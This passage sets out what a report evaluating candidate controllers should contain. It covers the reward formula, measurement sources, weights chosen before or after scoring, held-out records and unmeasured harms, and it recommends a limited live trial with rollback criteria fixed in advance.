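The margins in the audit row include the sampling error of both the log and the audit. The report also needs to give the reward formula, the source of each reading, how the engineers treated gaps and delays, and who chose the weights and when, so that someone else can recalculate the reward. If the team changed the weights after seeing any scores, the report should also include the results under the old weights. It should state how many candidates the team tried and which records the team kept back for the final evaluation. For a learned model, it should include the tests of how predictions respond to changed settings.

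The report should list the harms that the team couldn't measure and the actions for which it has no data. If a candidate controller relies heavily on actions without data, the report should give no value for that controller, or only a range with its assumptions stated.

For B, the engineers could reasonably recommend a limited live trial. They should write down in advance which measurements they will take, including bottle tests during high-load hours, and what result would make them switch back to the old controller. The audit applies only to the analyser as it was during those six weeks. If someone moves or recalibrates it, the correction no longer holds and the team has to test new bottles.
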